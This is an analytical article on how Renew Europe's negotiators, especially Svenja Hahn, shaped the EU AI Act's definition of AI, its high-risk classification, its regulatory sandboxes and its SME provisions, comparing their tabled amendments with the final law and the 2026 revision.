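# Renew Europe and the EU AI Act: innovation, small firms and the risk-based approach

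## What Renew Europe said it wanted from the AI Act

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. It sets duties for companies that develop AI systems and organisations that use them, with stricter duties for riskier uses. Renew Europe is the liberal and centrist group in the European Parliament. Its member parties include France's Renaissance, Germany's Free Democrats (FDP) and the Dutch VVD. In the 2019–2024 Parliament, which negotiated and passed the Act, it was the third-largest group, with just over 100 members, after the centre-right European People's Party (EPP) and the Social Democrats (S&D). Those two groups did not have a majority between them, so Renew Europe's president, Valérie Hayer, called its members "kingmakers" in *2019-2024 Achievements* (2024), the group's brochure for voters.

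Renew Europe campaigned for an AI Act that would protect fundamental rights without burdening innovation. It supplied one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act.

### The law and its passage

The European Parliament's legislative summary, *Artificial intelligence act*, describes the four levels of the Act's risk-based approach. The Act bans a few practices, including social scoring. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet requirements such as those for risk management, data, documentation and human oversight. Most are for sensitive uses listed in Annex III, which include hiring, credit scoring and policing. Limited-risk systems, such as tools that make deepfakes, must meet transparency requirements. All other systems, such as spam filters, face few or no new requirements. The final law also has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks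 and which other firms build into their own products. The Commission's original proposal had no such rules.

The European Commission proposed the Act in April 2021. An EU bill of this kind needs the agreement of both Parliament and the Council, where the member states' governments sit. In Parliament, a committee appoints a rapporteur to draft its report on the bill, and the other political groups each name a shadow rapporteur to negotiate compromises. Members may formally propose amendments, and other committees may send opinions. After Parliament votes on its position, its negotiators settle the final wording with the Council and the Commission in closed meetings called trilogues.

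The Council adopted its position in December 2022. Parliament's lead committees voted in May 2023, and the full Parliament adopted its negotiating position in June with 499 votes in favour. Trilogues ran from June to December. In *The European AI Act is here!* (2023), Thierry Breton, then the commissioner for the internal market, said the last round lasted 37 hours. It ended in a provisional deal on the night of 8 to 9 December. Parliament approved the deal on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions. The Council followed in May, and the Act entered into force on 1 August. Its duties take effect in stages, and a revision agreed in May 2026 delays some of them.

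### The group's negotiators

Two committees shared the lead on the bill, so it had two rapporteurs. Brando Benifei, an Italian Social Democrat, led for the internal market and consumer protection committee. Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian member of Renew Europe, led for the civil liberties committee. The OECD's profile *Dragoș Tudorache* describes him as a former judge who had already chaired Parliament's special committee on AI (AIDA). A rapporteur has to assemble a majority, so Tudorache's statements tend to mix what the group wanted with the compromise he had to win support for.

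Svenja Hahn of the FDP was the group's shadow rapporteur in the internal market committee and made most of its sharper arguments about innovation. Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records, lists 363 amendments under her name in *Activities of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)*. Nicola Beer, also of the FDP, was shadow rapporteur on the industry committee's opinion, and Parltrack's *Activities of Nicola BEER related to 2021/0106(COD)* lists 313. These totals are a poor measure of effort or ideas, because several members often sign the same amendment and Hahn's list contains pairs with identical wording.

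Karen Melchior, a Danish member, negotiated for the group in the legal affairs committee. According to the European Parliament's *Karen MELCHIOR* profile, she left her national party, Det Radikale Venstre, in August 2022 and stayed in Renew Europe as an independent. The EPP led the opinions of both the industry and legal affairs committees (European Parliament minutes, 2022), so Beer and Melchior each negotiated with an EPP rapporteur. Renew Europe led the environment committee's opinion through the Spanish member Susana Solís Pérez.

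The group's negotiators stressed different things, so "Renew Europe wanted" is shorthand for a range of views. In *AI Act*, a page on her website, Melchior takes credit for a right to an explanation of AI decisions, a right to complain, and bans on practices such as predictive policing. The page does not mention costs for firms. Hahn also campaigned for civil rights, but she often raised the burden on companies.

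### The 2020 position paper

The group launched a position paper on AI in February 2020, about a week before the Commission published its White Paper on the subject. In its launch statement, *Artificial Intelligence*, Renew Europe presented the paper as the first comprehensive vision of AI from any political group. The paper proposed investment, data infrastructure, research and common ethical norms at European level. It also accepted legislation "where needed", starting with mandatory measures against practices that could undermine fundamental rights. Andrus Ansip, a former Estonian prime minister, argued that without a common approach, member states would pass their own rules and firms would face a fragmented single market. The ALDE Party's *Vestager presents strategies to achieve a Digital EU* (2020) summarised the paper in similar terms, adding accountability, transparency and data protection.

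An op-ed gave more detail. Ansip, Beer and colleagues (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence*, called for legislation "on a risk-based approach, where needed", and for further requirements sector by sector. They wanted producers and operators to anticipate misuse of their own technology. They questioned whether live facial recognition in a city was compatible with European values, but did not propose a ban. Much of the rest concerned coordinated public investment, new ways to attract private capital, and the free flow of non-personal data. They mentioned the OECD only as a forum where Europe could promote its norms. Neither the op-ed nor the launch statement mentioned regulatory sandboxes, supervised schemes in which firms develop and test systems with a regulator's guidance before release.

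Others shared Renew Europe's support for a risk-based approach and its warning against too much law. Parliament's internal market committee had already backed a risk-based approach on 23 January 2020, according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence*. The White Paper followed on 19 February, the day the op-ed appeared. According to Clifford Chance's *New legislation for AI in Europe* (2020), it proposed to treat an application as high-risk only if both its sector and its use carried significant risk, with exceptions for cases such as recruitment and remote biometric identification. Breton had told Parliament on 10 February that he wanted confidence in AI without over-regulation, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament weighs in on future White Paper on Artificial Intelligence*.

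Renew Europe planned to present its paper to Breton and to Margrethe Vestager, the Commission's executive vice-president for digital policy, and its 2024 brochure lists both under the group's "influence and position in Europe". Either the group or the Commission could easily have influenced the other, so it is hard to say who persuaded whom.

Members' reactions to the White Paper also contain two theories of how regulation affects competitiveness. In Renew Europe's *Ethical considerations must come first in Europe’s AI strategy* (2020), Tudorache argued that transparency and accountability create trust, and that European AI becomes competitive when people trust it enough to use it. On this view, protecting rights helps European industry. Dita Charanzová, the group's coordinator in the internal market committee, saw more of a trade-off. In Renew Europe's *Shaping Europe’s digital future* (2020),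 she said that regulation should set out principles and must not stand in the way of innovation, because the private sector would do the rest. The two theories lead to the same policy when a safeguard costs firms little. They lead to different policies when it costs firms a lot and the gain in trust is uncertain, and the 2020 statements contain no rule for such cases.

### From the proposal to Hahn's interviews

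Renew Europe welcomed the Commission's proposal warmly in April 2021, but in rather general terms. In the group's *Artificial Intelligence in Europe*, its president at the time, Dacian Cioloș, hoped the law would set a trend as the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, had done. He promised to judge it on the balance between technological opportunity and fundamental rights, but asked for no specific change. Tudorache was a little more concrete a month later in Science|Business' *EU’s artificial intelligence rules must not block innovation*, where he welcomed a differentiated system for high-risk uses that avoided a one-size-fits-all rule.

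Hahn told Reuters in March 2022 that the definition of AI and the types of risk still needed work, and that the Act should not bring in matters from the GDPR, according to PYMNTS's *Europeans Should Benefit From AI Rules, Says Lawmaker* (2022). In an April interview with eco, a German internet industry association, she called overregulation of harmless applications "the biggest killer of innovation" (*The Parliamentary View*, 2022). She wanted "narrow framework laws", little bureaucracy for start-ups and small firms, and no new rules on matters that other laws already covered. She also attacked conservatives for their "surveillance fantasies".

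This interview is probably the most useful of the early sources because it makes "overregulation" specific enough to check. A reader can see whether the final Act covers harmless uses, whether it duplicates other laws and how much paperwork it requires of a small firm.

The group began publicly supporting sandboxes at about the same time. When the AIDA committee adopted its final report in March 2022, Renew Europe (2022) highlighted the report's support for sandboxes and for legal and technical help to small and medium-sized enterprises (SMEs, which EU law defines as firms with fewer than 250 staff and limited turnover or assets). But the Commission's 2021 proposal had already provided for sandboxes. The AIDA report was also a cross-party text. Axel Voss of the EPP drafted it, and Parliament adopted it by 495 votes to 34, with 102 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Report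 on Artificial Intelligence in a Digital Age*.

### From the committee vote to the final vote

After the committee vote in May 2023, Hahn said in Renew Europe's *AI Act* (2023) that Parliament's text bore "a clear liberal handwriting". She contrasted it with conservative wishes for surveillance and left-wing "fantasies of over-regulation", and said stronger sandboxes were a personal priority.

The statement on the June plenary vote had the slogan "Innovative, safe and without overregulation. One market, one rule, made in Europe." In *Safe and innovative AI rules*, Martens-Preiss also quoted Tudorache's list of group priorities in Parliament's text. The list included stronger sandboxes, legal clarity, a self-assessment regime to reduce compliance costs, and "reasonable but important" rules for foundation models, Parliament's term at the time for large models with many uses. Hahn welcomed quality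 standards for such models in place of bans or a blanket high-risk label. The group also said that many of its priorities had made it into the Commission's original proposal.

CCIA Europe, a lobby group for technology companies, called Parliament's changes "a clear departure" from the risk-based approach because they extended strict requirements to further cases. The group has an obvious interest in lighter rules, but its complaint shows that the description "without overregulation" was contested.

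After the December deal, Hahn told Reuters (2023) that the negotiators had prevented "massive overregulation", but conceded that they had not won a complete ban on real-time biometric identification. In Renew Europe's statement *AI Act* (2023), she promised that small firms building on systems such as ChatGPT would not face unnecessary burdens. Renew Europe issued another statement, also titled *AI Act*, on the final vote in March 2024, and credited itself with a "crucial role" on general-purpose AI, governance, sandboxes and a ban on predictive policing.

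Across these four years some arguments hardly changed, while others arrived late:

| Argument | Earliest group statement | Later statements |
|---|---|---|
| Fundamental rights | February 2020 | All |
| Europe as global standard-setter | February 2020 | All |
| One market, not national rules | February 2020 | Mainly 2023 |
| Legal clarity for firms | February 2020 | Mainly 2023 |
| Support for small firms | February 2020 | All from March 2022 |
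| Regulatory sandboxes | March 2022 | May and June 2023, March 2024 |
| Rules for general-purpose models | May 2023 | June and December 2023, March 2024 |
| Alignment with the OECD definition of AI | March 2024 | None |

General-purpose AI appeared late in the press statements, but amendments that Hahn signed in 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, already dealt with it and mentioned the OECD's work on definitions. Press officers seem to have taken up general-purpose models once the public had heard of them.

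### Hahn's list of successes

At the final vote, Hahn named the risk classification, the sandboxes and the alignment of the AI definition with the OECD's as "important successes" for European innovation and small firms. She added that she "had strived for an even more innovation-friendly regulation". Her list is more believable because she didn't claim to have got everything she wanted, though saying so was also convenient for an FDP politician addressing business voters who disliked the law.

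All three successes concern points on which other institutions had also sought changes. According to Parliament's summary, the Council's position of December 2022 narrowed the definition of AI, added a filter so that systems unlikely to cause serious harm would not be classed as high-risk, and substantially rewrote the provisions on sandboxes. Rival groups made similar claims. In an earlier debate on AI ethics, Geoffroy Didier of the EPP Group said that his side had convinced all the political groups to regulate only high-risk technologies, so as not to hinder innovation, particularly among SMEs. Renew Europe and the EPP can both have wanted this, but they cannot each have persuaded the other.

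Press statements are good evidence of how a group wants a particular audience to see it. The 2024 brochure, written for voters, describes the AI Act through its bans, its transparency duties and the right to challenge a decision, and its page on the Act doesn't mention sandboxes or the OECD. Tabled amendments are better evidence of what members wanted, because they commit their signatories to exact words. But an amendment may be an opening bid, and one signed by a few Renew members is not necessarily the position of the whole group.

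Renew Europe's influence on the AI Act is harder to establish than its stated aims. The strongest documentary evidence would be wording that only Renew members had proposed and that later appeared in the law. A match on something the Council or the EPP also wanted is much weaker evidence, since the law might have read the same without Renew. The final vote does not settle the question, because even if all 102 members the group counted in 2024 voted in favour, at least 421 of the 523 votes for the text came from outside the group. Negotiators bargained over the final wording behind closed doors in trilogue, and their own accounts are often the only record of who gave way.

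## The definition of AI and the high-risk category: amendments compared with the law

In March 2024 Hahn counted the definition of AI and the risk classification among her successes. The definition determines which software the AI Act covers, and the classification determines which of that software must meet the high-risk requirements. Narrowing either provision can spare harmless software, and Hahn had tried to narrow both in the amendments she signed in June 2022.

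### From a list of techniques to the OECD's wording

The Commission's 2021 proposal defined an AI system as software that generates outputs such as content, predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives set by humans. Its developers also had to have used at least one technique from a list in Annex I. The list had three points:

- (a) machine learning, in which a system builds its model from data;
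- (b) logic- and knowledge-based approaches, such as expert systems, in which people encode the knowledge themselves;
- (c) statistical approaches, Bayesian estimation, and search and optimisation methods.

(Annex I of the final Act is an unrelated list of product laws.)

Point (c) was the most awkward. Trincado Castán (2024) notes in *The legal concept of artificial intelligence* that almost any software relies on such methods. Some critics concluded that the Act would cover virtually every computer program.

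The OECD's 2019 definition described AI as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions for human-defined objectives, influences "real or virtual environments" and operates with "varying levels of autonomy". It did not include a list of techniques. The United States copied this definition into a federal law in 2020.

Hahn's amendments, collected in Parltrack's *363 Amendments of Svenja HAHN related to 2021/0106(COD)*, brought the definition of AI closer to the OECD's and shortened the list in Annex I. Amendment 358, to a recital, proposed a definition "in line with internationally accepted definitions" and a dialogue with the OECD in case it changed its own. Amendment 912, to the definition itself, added the OECD's phrases on environments and autonomy but kept the Commission's word "software". Amendments 3017 and 3024 deleted points (b) and (c) of Annex I, leaving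 only machine learning.

These proposals don't fit together well, because the OECD's definition doesn't depend on technique, so aligning with it could not confine the law to machine learning. Amendment 912 also seems to have changed the Commission's wording from "is developed with" an Annex I technique to "can be developed with" one. This reading is uncertain because Parltrack runs deleted and inserted words together, but if it is right, the shortened list would have been little more than a set of examples. The deletions still make the intention fairly clear.

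Renew Europe did not have a single position on the definition of AI. Hahn tabled amendment 912 with five colleagues, three of them also from the FDP, according to the European Parliament's *Draft Voting List* (2023). Morten Løkkegaard, a Danish member of the group, tabled his own definition. Tudorache signed many of Hahn's amendments but not amendment 912. In the European Parliament's *Draft Report* (2022), he and Benifei kept the list of techniques in the recital on the definition and removed the words "human-defined" before "objectives", which if anything broadened the description. Tudorache told the committees in May 2022 that a narrow definition "would leave gaps", according to Agence Europe's *Artificial intelligence, Tudorache-Benifei report extends list of systems qualified as ‘high risk’*.

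Members outside Renew wanted some of the same changes as Hahn. Axel Voss's draft opinion for the legal affairs committee, published in March 2022, was close to her position on techniques. Trincado Castán notes that it limited the definition to automated learning and left out logic-based systems, although it kept some optimisation methods. In the same month, Eva Maydell, the EPP member who led the industry committee's opinion, asked for an internationally recognised definition. Parltrack records that in Maydell's committee Nicola Beer proposed replacing "software" with the OECD's "machine-based system". Beer's wording is closer to the final law than Hahn's, although Beer also signed amendment 912.

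In 2022 the Council removed Annex I but wrote machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches into the definition. It moved the statistical and optimisation methods into recitals that explained those two categories. Parliament's political groups agreed in March 2023 on a definition that was close to the OECD's and named no techniques, and the plenary adopted it in June.

The OECD revised its own definition in November 2023, during the trilogues. It replaced "human-defined objectives" with "explicit or implicit objectives" and added that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". Article 3(1) of the final Act follows the revised text almost word for word. The main difference is that the Act includes autonomy and possible adaptiveness after deployment in the definition, while the OECD mentions them in a separate sentence.

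| Version | What it defines | Techniques named | Logic-based systems |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD, 2019 | Machine-based system | None | Not excluded |
| Commission, 2021 | Software | Three groups, in Annex I | Covered |
| Hahn, 2022 | Software | Machine learning | Apparently excluded |
| Council, 2022 | System | Machine learning, logic- and knowledge-based | Covered |
| Parliament, 2023 | Machine-based system | None | Not excluded |
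| OECD, 2023 | Machine-based system that infers | None | Not excluded |
| Final Act, 2024 | Machine-based system that infers | None in the article, two groups in recital 12 | Covered |

Hahn got the alignment with the OECD she had asked for, but not a law confined to machine learning. Recital 12 of the final Act lists both machine learning and logic- and knowledge-based approaches as techniques that enable a system to infer. It excludes only systems that execute operations automatically under rules defined solely by people.

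### How much the definition matters

MYCIN, an expert system developed in 1972, diagnosed patients from blood tests by applying rules that its developers had taken from doctors. Hahn's deletion of point (b) would probably have put a modern system of this kind outside the Act, even if a hospital or a benefits office relied on it for serious decisions.

Supporters of a narrow definition argue that machine learning raises distinct problems because nobody may be able to explain why a model gave a particular answer. They also point to compliance costs. Trincado Castán expects these to hurt small companies most if the law covers ordinary software, and cites estimates from about €5,000 to €400,000, though other researchers dispute their precision.

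Supporters of a broad definition argue that someone who loses a benefit because of a faulty program is no better off if programmers wrote its rules by hand. They also argue that a list of techniques gives developers a reason to choose methods that are not on it. Some researchers add that expert systems explain their answers well, so users may follow bad advice because the explanation sounds plausible.

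The argument for a broad definition seems stronger, mainly because meeting the definition does not by itself trigger the high-risk duties. A stock-control program can count as an AI system and still face almost no requirements. A narrow definition that excludes a technique exempts its dangerous uses as well as its harmless ones. The cost objection is stronger if the high-risk category is too wide or if firms cannot tell whether the Act applies to them.

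In February 2025 the Commission issued non-binding guidelines to reduce that uncertainty. They treat early expert systems for medical diagnosis as AI, but exclude basic data processing, classical heuristics, some simple prediction systems and certain uses of established methods such as linear and logistic regression. Firms that use ordinary statistics thus got part of what deleting point (c) would have given them, but through the Commission's interpretation and two and a half years later.

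### When a listed use is high-risk

Under the 2021 proposal, an AI system was high-risk if its intended use was among the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. The provider could not avoid the requirements by showing that its product was harmless.

Hahn's amendments 1437 and 1456 would have replaced this rule with a case-by-case test. A further amendment, 3045, renamed Annex III a list of "critical areas". A provider whose system had a purpose in one of these areas would:

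1. name the possible harms to life, health, safety or fundamental rights, and assess how likely and severe they were;
2. name the system's potential benefits;
3. set out measures against the likely harms, and assess whether bad outcomes could be reversed;
4. consider how far the system made decisions outside human influence.

The high-risk requirements would apply only if this assessment showed that "significant harm" was likely. Even then, the provider would have to comply only in a way "appropriate and proportionate" to the risks it had found.

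Under Amendment 940, harm counted as significant only if it was material and its severity was "exceptional", for instance because it was hard to reverse or because the person affected depended on the outcome.

This filter had wider support in Renew than the definition did. The twelve signatories of amendment 1456 included Sophie in 't Veld, a Dutch member known for her work on civil liberties, so it was not purely an FDP project. Tudorache signed the definition of significant harm but neither of the amendments that used it. He and nine other members tabled a separate amendment to the same paragraph, as did Voss, Deirdre Clune and Maydell of the EPP. Tudorache's draft report had lengthened the list of high-risk uses, adding systems intended for children and systems that parties use to influence voters, among others.

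The committees settled the definition of AI and the high-risk classification through compromise amendments. Under the European Parliament's voting list, the individual amendments fell once the compromises passed, so no separate vote shows how many members supported Hahn's wording.

The Council's 2022 filter was narrower than Hahn's, which depended on a general assessment of harm. Under the Council's version, an Annex III system would be high-risk unless its output was "purely accessory" to the decision and therefore unlikely to lead to a significant risk.

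Parliament's 2023 text came closer to Hahn's approach. It referred to "critical areas and use cases" and treated a listed system as high-risk only if it posed a "significant risk of harm" to health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike amendment 1456, it required providers that thought their system fell below the threshold to send the national authority a reasoned notification. The authority then had three months to object, and a provider that misclassified a system and released it before that deadline faced fines.

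During the trilogues, the negotiators worked on a list of specific exemptions. Parliament's legal service criticised a draft in an opinion that Euractiv reported in October 2023. The lawyers objected that the conditions threatened legal certainty by leaving providers too much room for subjective judgment, and that the exemptions were hard to reconcile with the Act's aim of addressing the harm that high-risk systems can cause.

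The negotiators kept the filter anyway. Under Article 6(3) of the final Act, a listed system is not high-risk if it poses no significant risk of harm, "including by not materially influencing the outcome of decision making". The exemption applies where the system does one of four things:

- performs a narrow procedural task;
- improves the result of something a person has already done;
- detects patterns in earlier decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
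- prepares for an assessment that falls under one of the uses in Annex III.

A system that profiles people is always high-risk. Profiling here means automated processing of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting how well they will do their job.

Hahn therefore got a filter, which the Council had also wanted, with a threshold of significant risk, but not the open-ended assessment or the proportionate duties. A provider whose system the filter does not exempt has to meet all the requirements.

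Some of her smaller amendments match the law more closely. Amendment 939 defined risk as a combination of the probability of harm and its severity, and Article 3(2) is nearly identical. But Voss, Clune and Maydell had tabled the same words, which are a standard formula in product safety. Amendment 1531 required the Commission to weigh the "magnitude and likelihood of benefit" when it considered adding uses to Annex III. That criterion is now in Article 7, but the Council's 2022 text had a very similar one. Amendment 1466, which Tudorache did sign, let the Commission remove entries as well as add them. The Council had proposed this too, and the final Act allows it under conditions.

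### A hiring tool under each version

A company might build a program that uses machine learning to convert CVs into a common format, so that a recruiter sees every applicant's education and work history in the same order. The program does not score applicants, but the company might later add a feature that ranks them by how well they are likely to perform.

| Version | Converts CVs | Ranks candidates |
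|---|---|---|
| Commission, 2021 | Probably high-risk | High-risk |
| Hahn, 2022 | Probably outside the high-risk rules | High-risk if the provider finds significant harm likely |
| Council, 2022 | Not high-risk if "purely accessory" | High-risk in most cases |
| Parliament, 2023 | Probably not high-risk, after notification | Probably high-risk |
| Final Act, 2024 | Not high-risk, but documented and registered | Always high-risk |

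The Commission's Annex III covered systems for "recruitment or selection", so the converter would probably have had to meet the same requirements as the ranking tool. Cases like this make Hahn's complaint about harmless applications persuasive. Her amendment 3108 limited the entry to systems that make autonomous decisions about recruitment or "materially influence" them, which would normally exclude the converter. The final Act reaches the same result differently, as Recital 53 gives the conversion of unstructured data into structured data as an example of a narrow procedural task.

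Hahn's version looks weak when applied to the ranking tool. Applicants depend on the outcome, which suggests exceptional severity under amendment 940. But the provider could argue that a recruiter makes the final choice, or that losing one job opportunity is not a material harm. Two companies with almost identical tools could reach opposite conclusions in good faith. The final Act avoids this argument because ranking people by predicted performance is profiling.

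Even the converter carries some risk. If it regularly drops foreign qualifications, some applicants will lose interviews without knowing why. If it starts to estimate an applicant's skill level from the text, it is evaluating the applicant rather than just formatting the text, and the provider needs to classify it again.

### Providers as judges of their own systems

The obvious objection to any such filter is that the provider saves money if it decides that its system is not high-risk, and the people who would be harmed take no part in the decision. This objection was especially strong against Amendment 1456, because the amendment did not require the provider to send its assessment to anyone.

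Article 6(4) of the final Act requires a provider that relies on the exemption to document its assessment before releasing the system, register the system in an EU database, and give authorities the documentation if they ask for it. The registration includes the exemption the provider relied on and a short summary of its reasons. Authorities can reassess the system, order the provider to comply, and fine the provider if it misclassified the system to avoid the requirements.

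Defenders of the filter can also point out that the Act generally relies on self-assessment, since most providers of high-risk Annex III systems assess their own compliance. A regulator that had to approve every CV converter would have less time for dangerous systems.

These are reasonable answers, but they depend on authorities having the staff to read the register and pick out doubtful entries. Parliament's 2023 version was stronger on this point because each notification would have gone to an authority with a deadline for objecting. Its drawback was that authorities would have received notifications for every harmless tool in a listed area, and small firms would have had to write them.

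### "Main" and necessary safety components

Article 6(1) separately classes some AI in products such as lifts and medical devices as high-risk. The Commission's 2021 text covered an AI system that was such a product, or a safety component of one, if EU law required a third party to assess the product before sale. In amendment 1423, Hahn and seven colleagues proposed covering only a "main safety component". They did not define "main", and the 2024 Act does not use the word. It defines a safety component broadly, as one that fulfils a safety function or whose failure endangers people or property.

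The 2026 revision reopened the question. A March 2026 negotiating draft from the European Parliament (2026) would have added the condition that the component's functioning be necessary for the product or AI system to comply with EU safety requirements.

A lift might rely mainly on a mechanical brake and also have an AI camera that stops the doors from closing on passengers. Hahn's wording would probably have left out the camera, because the brake is the main safety component. The 2026 draft would have covered the camera if the lift needed it to meet the safety requirements, but not if it was an extra precaution. Neither wording is narrower in every case, but the 2026 test is easier to apply because an engineer can check a component against legal requirements but has no obvious way to decide which of several components is the main one.

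The draft came from the two co-rapporteurs on the revision, whom the European Parliament lists as Arba Kokalari (EPP) and Michael McNamara (Renew Europe).

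## Sandboxes, small firms and open source: amendments compared with the law

Hahn's list of successes in March 2024 also included regulatory sandboxes. The Commission had already proposed them in 2021, along with priority access and lower fees for the smallest firms, so Parliament could take credit only for what it added.

### How a firm goes through a sandbox

A start-up with a program that ranks job applicants would go through four stages under the final Act:

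1. It applies to a national authority, alone or with a partner such as an employer. Under the European Commission's *Article 58*, the official online text of that provision, the authority must use transparent and fair criteria and decide within three months. SMEs pay nothing, apart from exceptional costs.
2. The start-up and the authority agree a sandbox plan, which sets out what the start-up will test, how and for how long.
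3. It develops and tests the program under supervision. It may try it on real applicants if it first agrees safeguards with the authority. If a significant risk appears and nobody can mitigate it, the authority can suspend the testing, according to WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union’s AI Act* (2024), a law firm's guide.
4. It leaves with an exit report, which covers the activities, the results and the lessons learned, as Germany's network regulator explains in the Bundesnetzagentur's *AI regulatory sandboxes*.

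The exit report is not a certificate, so the start-up must still carry out a conformity assessment, the check that a high-risk system meets the Act's requirements before release. Authorities must take the report "positively into account", which should speed up the assessment.

The law still applies in a sandbox. Participants remain liable for damage to third parties, as WilmerHale points out, but they are protected from fines under the AI Act if they keep to the sandbox plan and follow the authority's guidance in good faith. The clause, which the law firm Hannes Snellman reproduces, extends this protection to other laws if the authorities responsible for them helped supervise the system and gave guidance.

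Article 59 also lets sandbox participants reuse personal data collected for another purpose, but only to develop systems that serve a substantial public interest in areas such as health or transport. A program for ranking applicants would probably not qualify. The Commission's proposal had a similar rule and required a published summary of each project's objectives and expected results. Hahn wanted the summary to also include non-confidential test results. The final Act does not require this, so the summary may leave out what the tests found.

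### What Hahn's amendments would have added

The 2021 proposal made sandboxes optional for member states, and the Council kept them optional in 2022. Parliament's 2023 text required at least one sandbox in every member state, and the final Act adopted that requirement with a deadline of 2 August 2026.

Hahn's amendments are unclear on this point. Amendment 2334 refers to a member state's "obligation in paragraph 1", but amendment 2294, which rewrote paragraph 1, contains no such obligation. It widened the range of bodies that could run a sandbox by adding the Commission and "other competent entities", which in a related amendment included regions and universities.

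| Hahn's proposal, 2022 | Final Act, 2024 |
|---|---|
| Start-ups can meet their conformity assessment duties through the sandbox at "significantly reduced costs" (2334) | Free entry for SMEs, but the assessment remains a separate duty |
| Participation has the same legal effects across the EU (2334) | Article 58 has almost the same wording |
| The Commission runs an EU sandbox programme (2340) | National sandboxes under common EU rules |
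| No fines for participants who follow the regulator's advice (2881) | Article 57 has this protection, with further conditions |

The conformity assessment proposal was probably the most valuable for start-ups, and the law contains only a weak version of it. Under Article 58, what firms learn in the sandbox should help them comply, but they must still complete the full assessment.

The recognition clause matches the law much more closely. Parltrack records that amendment 2334 called for participation to be "uniformly recognised" with "the same legal effects across the Union". Article 58 contains both phrases. It also includes Hahn's "simple, easily intelligible" procedures for firms with limited legal capacity. Both Article 58 and amendment 3312, which set out the details of the Commission programme, mention tools for "testing, benchmarking, assessing and explaining" AI systems.

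These overlaps are too long to be a coincidence, but other members may have tabled the same text.

Amendment 2881 is a weaker case. A draft compromise of October 2022 listed it among the amendments that would fall, but Parliament's 2023 text still protected participants from fines. The Council's position of December 2022 did too, so the protection had support well beyond Hahn.

### Late sandboxes and the 2026 revision

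Most member states were not ready for the deadline. *AI regulatory sandboxes* (Marcelin, 2026), a briefing from Parliament's research service, reports a count from August 2025. Only Spain had a working sandbox, which had opened in 2025 with 12 high-risk systems. Five states were setting one up, four had announced plans, and 16 had not communicated any (the categories leave one state out).

The EU still had only one AI Act sandbox in May 2026, according to The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* (2026). A year earlier, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Regulatory Sandbox Approaches* (2025) had also included Denmark's. The sources may define these sandboxes differently, but on either count at least 25 of the 27 member states had none.

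The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) revised the Act and moved the deadline to 2 August 2027. It entered into force on 27 July 2026 (Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026), six days before the old deadline.

National authorities had also been waiting for the Commission's detailed rules. The Commission consulted on a draft in December 2025 (Digital Policy Alert, *European Commission closes consultation on draft Implementing Regulation*, 2025). The rules were still a draft in March 2026, when the data protection supervisor for the EU's institutions commented on them (EDPS, 2026). Amendment 2334 would have given the Commission 12 months from the Act's entry into force, making the rules due by August 2025. The Commission might have missed that deadline, but national authorities could have planned around it.

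The revision also allows the AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, to set up a sandbox at EU level. This looks like a late version of Hahn's Commission programme, but much narrower, because the AI Office may admit only systems that it supervises itself. These are mainly systems whose provider also developed the underlying general-purpose model, and those that form part of very large online platforms or search engines.

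A start-up that builds a hiring tool on another company's model would therefore normally have to use a national sandbox. SMEs have priority in the AI Office's sandbox, but few train their own general-purpose models. Hahn's programme would have been open to start-ups in general, foreign providers and individual researchers.

### Do sandboxes help innovation?

Much of the evidence for sandboxes comes from British finance. The Future of Life Institute reports that firms that completed testing in the UK financial regulator's sandbox received 6.6 times as much fintech investment as their peers, and that the sandbox cut the average time for market authorisation by 40%.

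The investment figure probably overstates the effect. The regulator selected the participants, and the figure covers only those that completed testing successfully, so many of them might have raised more money than their peers anyway. The time saved on authorisation is a more convincing benefit, but it may not carry over to AI. A financial firm often needs a regulator's permission before it can trade, whereas most providers of high-risk Annex III systems assess their own systems and so have no wait for approval to shorten.

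Sandboxes also differ in what they offer. In December 2026, member states agreed common principles for sandboxes in all sectors, based on a recommendation the Commission had proposed in September. *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators* (The Brussels Times, 2026) reports that such schemes may include temporary exemptions from specific legal requirements. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026) calls the recommendation a quiet attempt to simplify regulation from the bottom up. The AI Act's sandboxes mainly offer advice and protection from fines, so results from schemes that waive rules are a poor guide to them.

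Marcelin cites a World Bank study of fintech sandboxes, which found benefits for regulators, firms and consumers but warned that extra paperwork and a lack of resources could outweigh them. These burdens are a serious problem for a start-up, whose staff can't work on the product while they prepare a sandbox application. They are also a problem for a small national authority that has to recruit AI specialists.

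Researchers have also raised the possibility that providers will choose the least strict sandbox. The recognition clause that Hahn sought could make this more likely. It spares a firm from repeating the same tests in several countries, but it also makes a lenient authority's exit report count everywhere. Common rules would reduce the incentive to seek out a lenient authority, so the delay to the Commission's rules matters.

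Perhaps the best early sign from Spain is that its authority drew on the sandbox to publish compliance guidelines in December 2025, which firms that never enter a sandbox can also use. But twelve systems in one country are far too few to show that the AI Act's sandboxes increase innovation, and Renew Europe was much more confident in them than the evidence justified.

### Support for small firms

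The Commission's proposal already required member states to give "small-scale providers" and start-ups priority access to sandboxes, run awareness campaigns for them and, where appropriate, set up a channel for their questions. Assessment bodies also had to reduce their fees for small-scale providers. These were micro and small enterprises, which under EU rules have fewer than 50 staff.

Hahn's amendments replaced the Commission's term "small-scale providers" with "SMEs and start-ups", as the final Act broadly does. This added firms with 50 to 249 staff. The change helps those firms, but priority access to sandboxes is less useful to a five-person company when more firms have it.

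| Measure | Commission, 2021 | Hahn, 2022 | Law after the 2026 revision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Priority sandbox access | Small-scale providers and start-ups | SMEs and start-ups | SMEs; small mid-caps only in the AI Office's sandbox |
| Lower assessment fees | Small-scale providers | SMEs and start-ups | SMEs |
| Help to take part in standards work | None | SMEs | SMEs |
| Credit-scoring exception | Small-scale providers, for their own use | SMEs and start-ups, for their own use | None |

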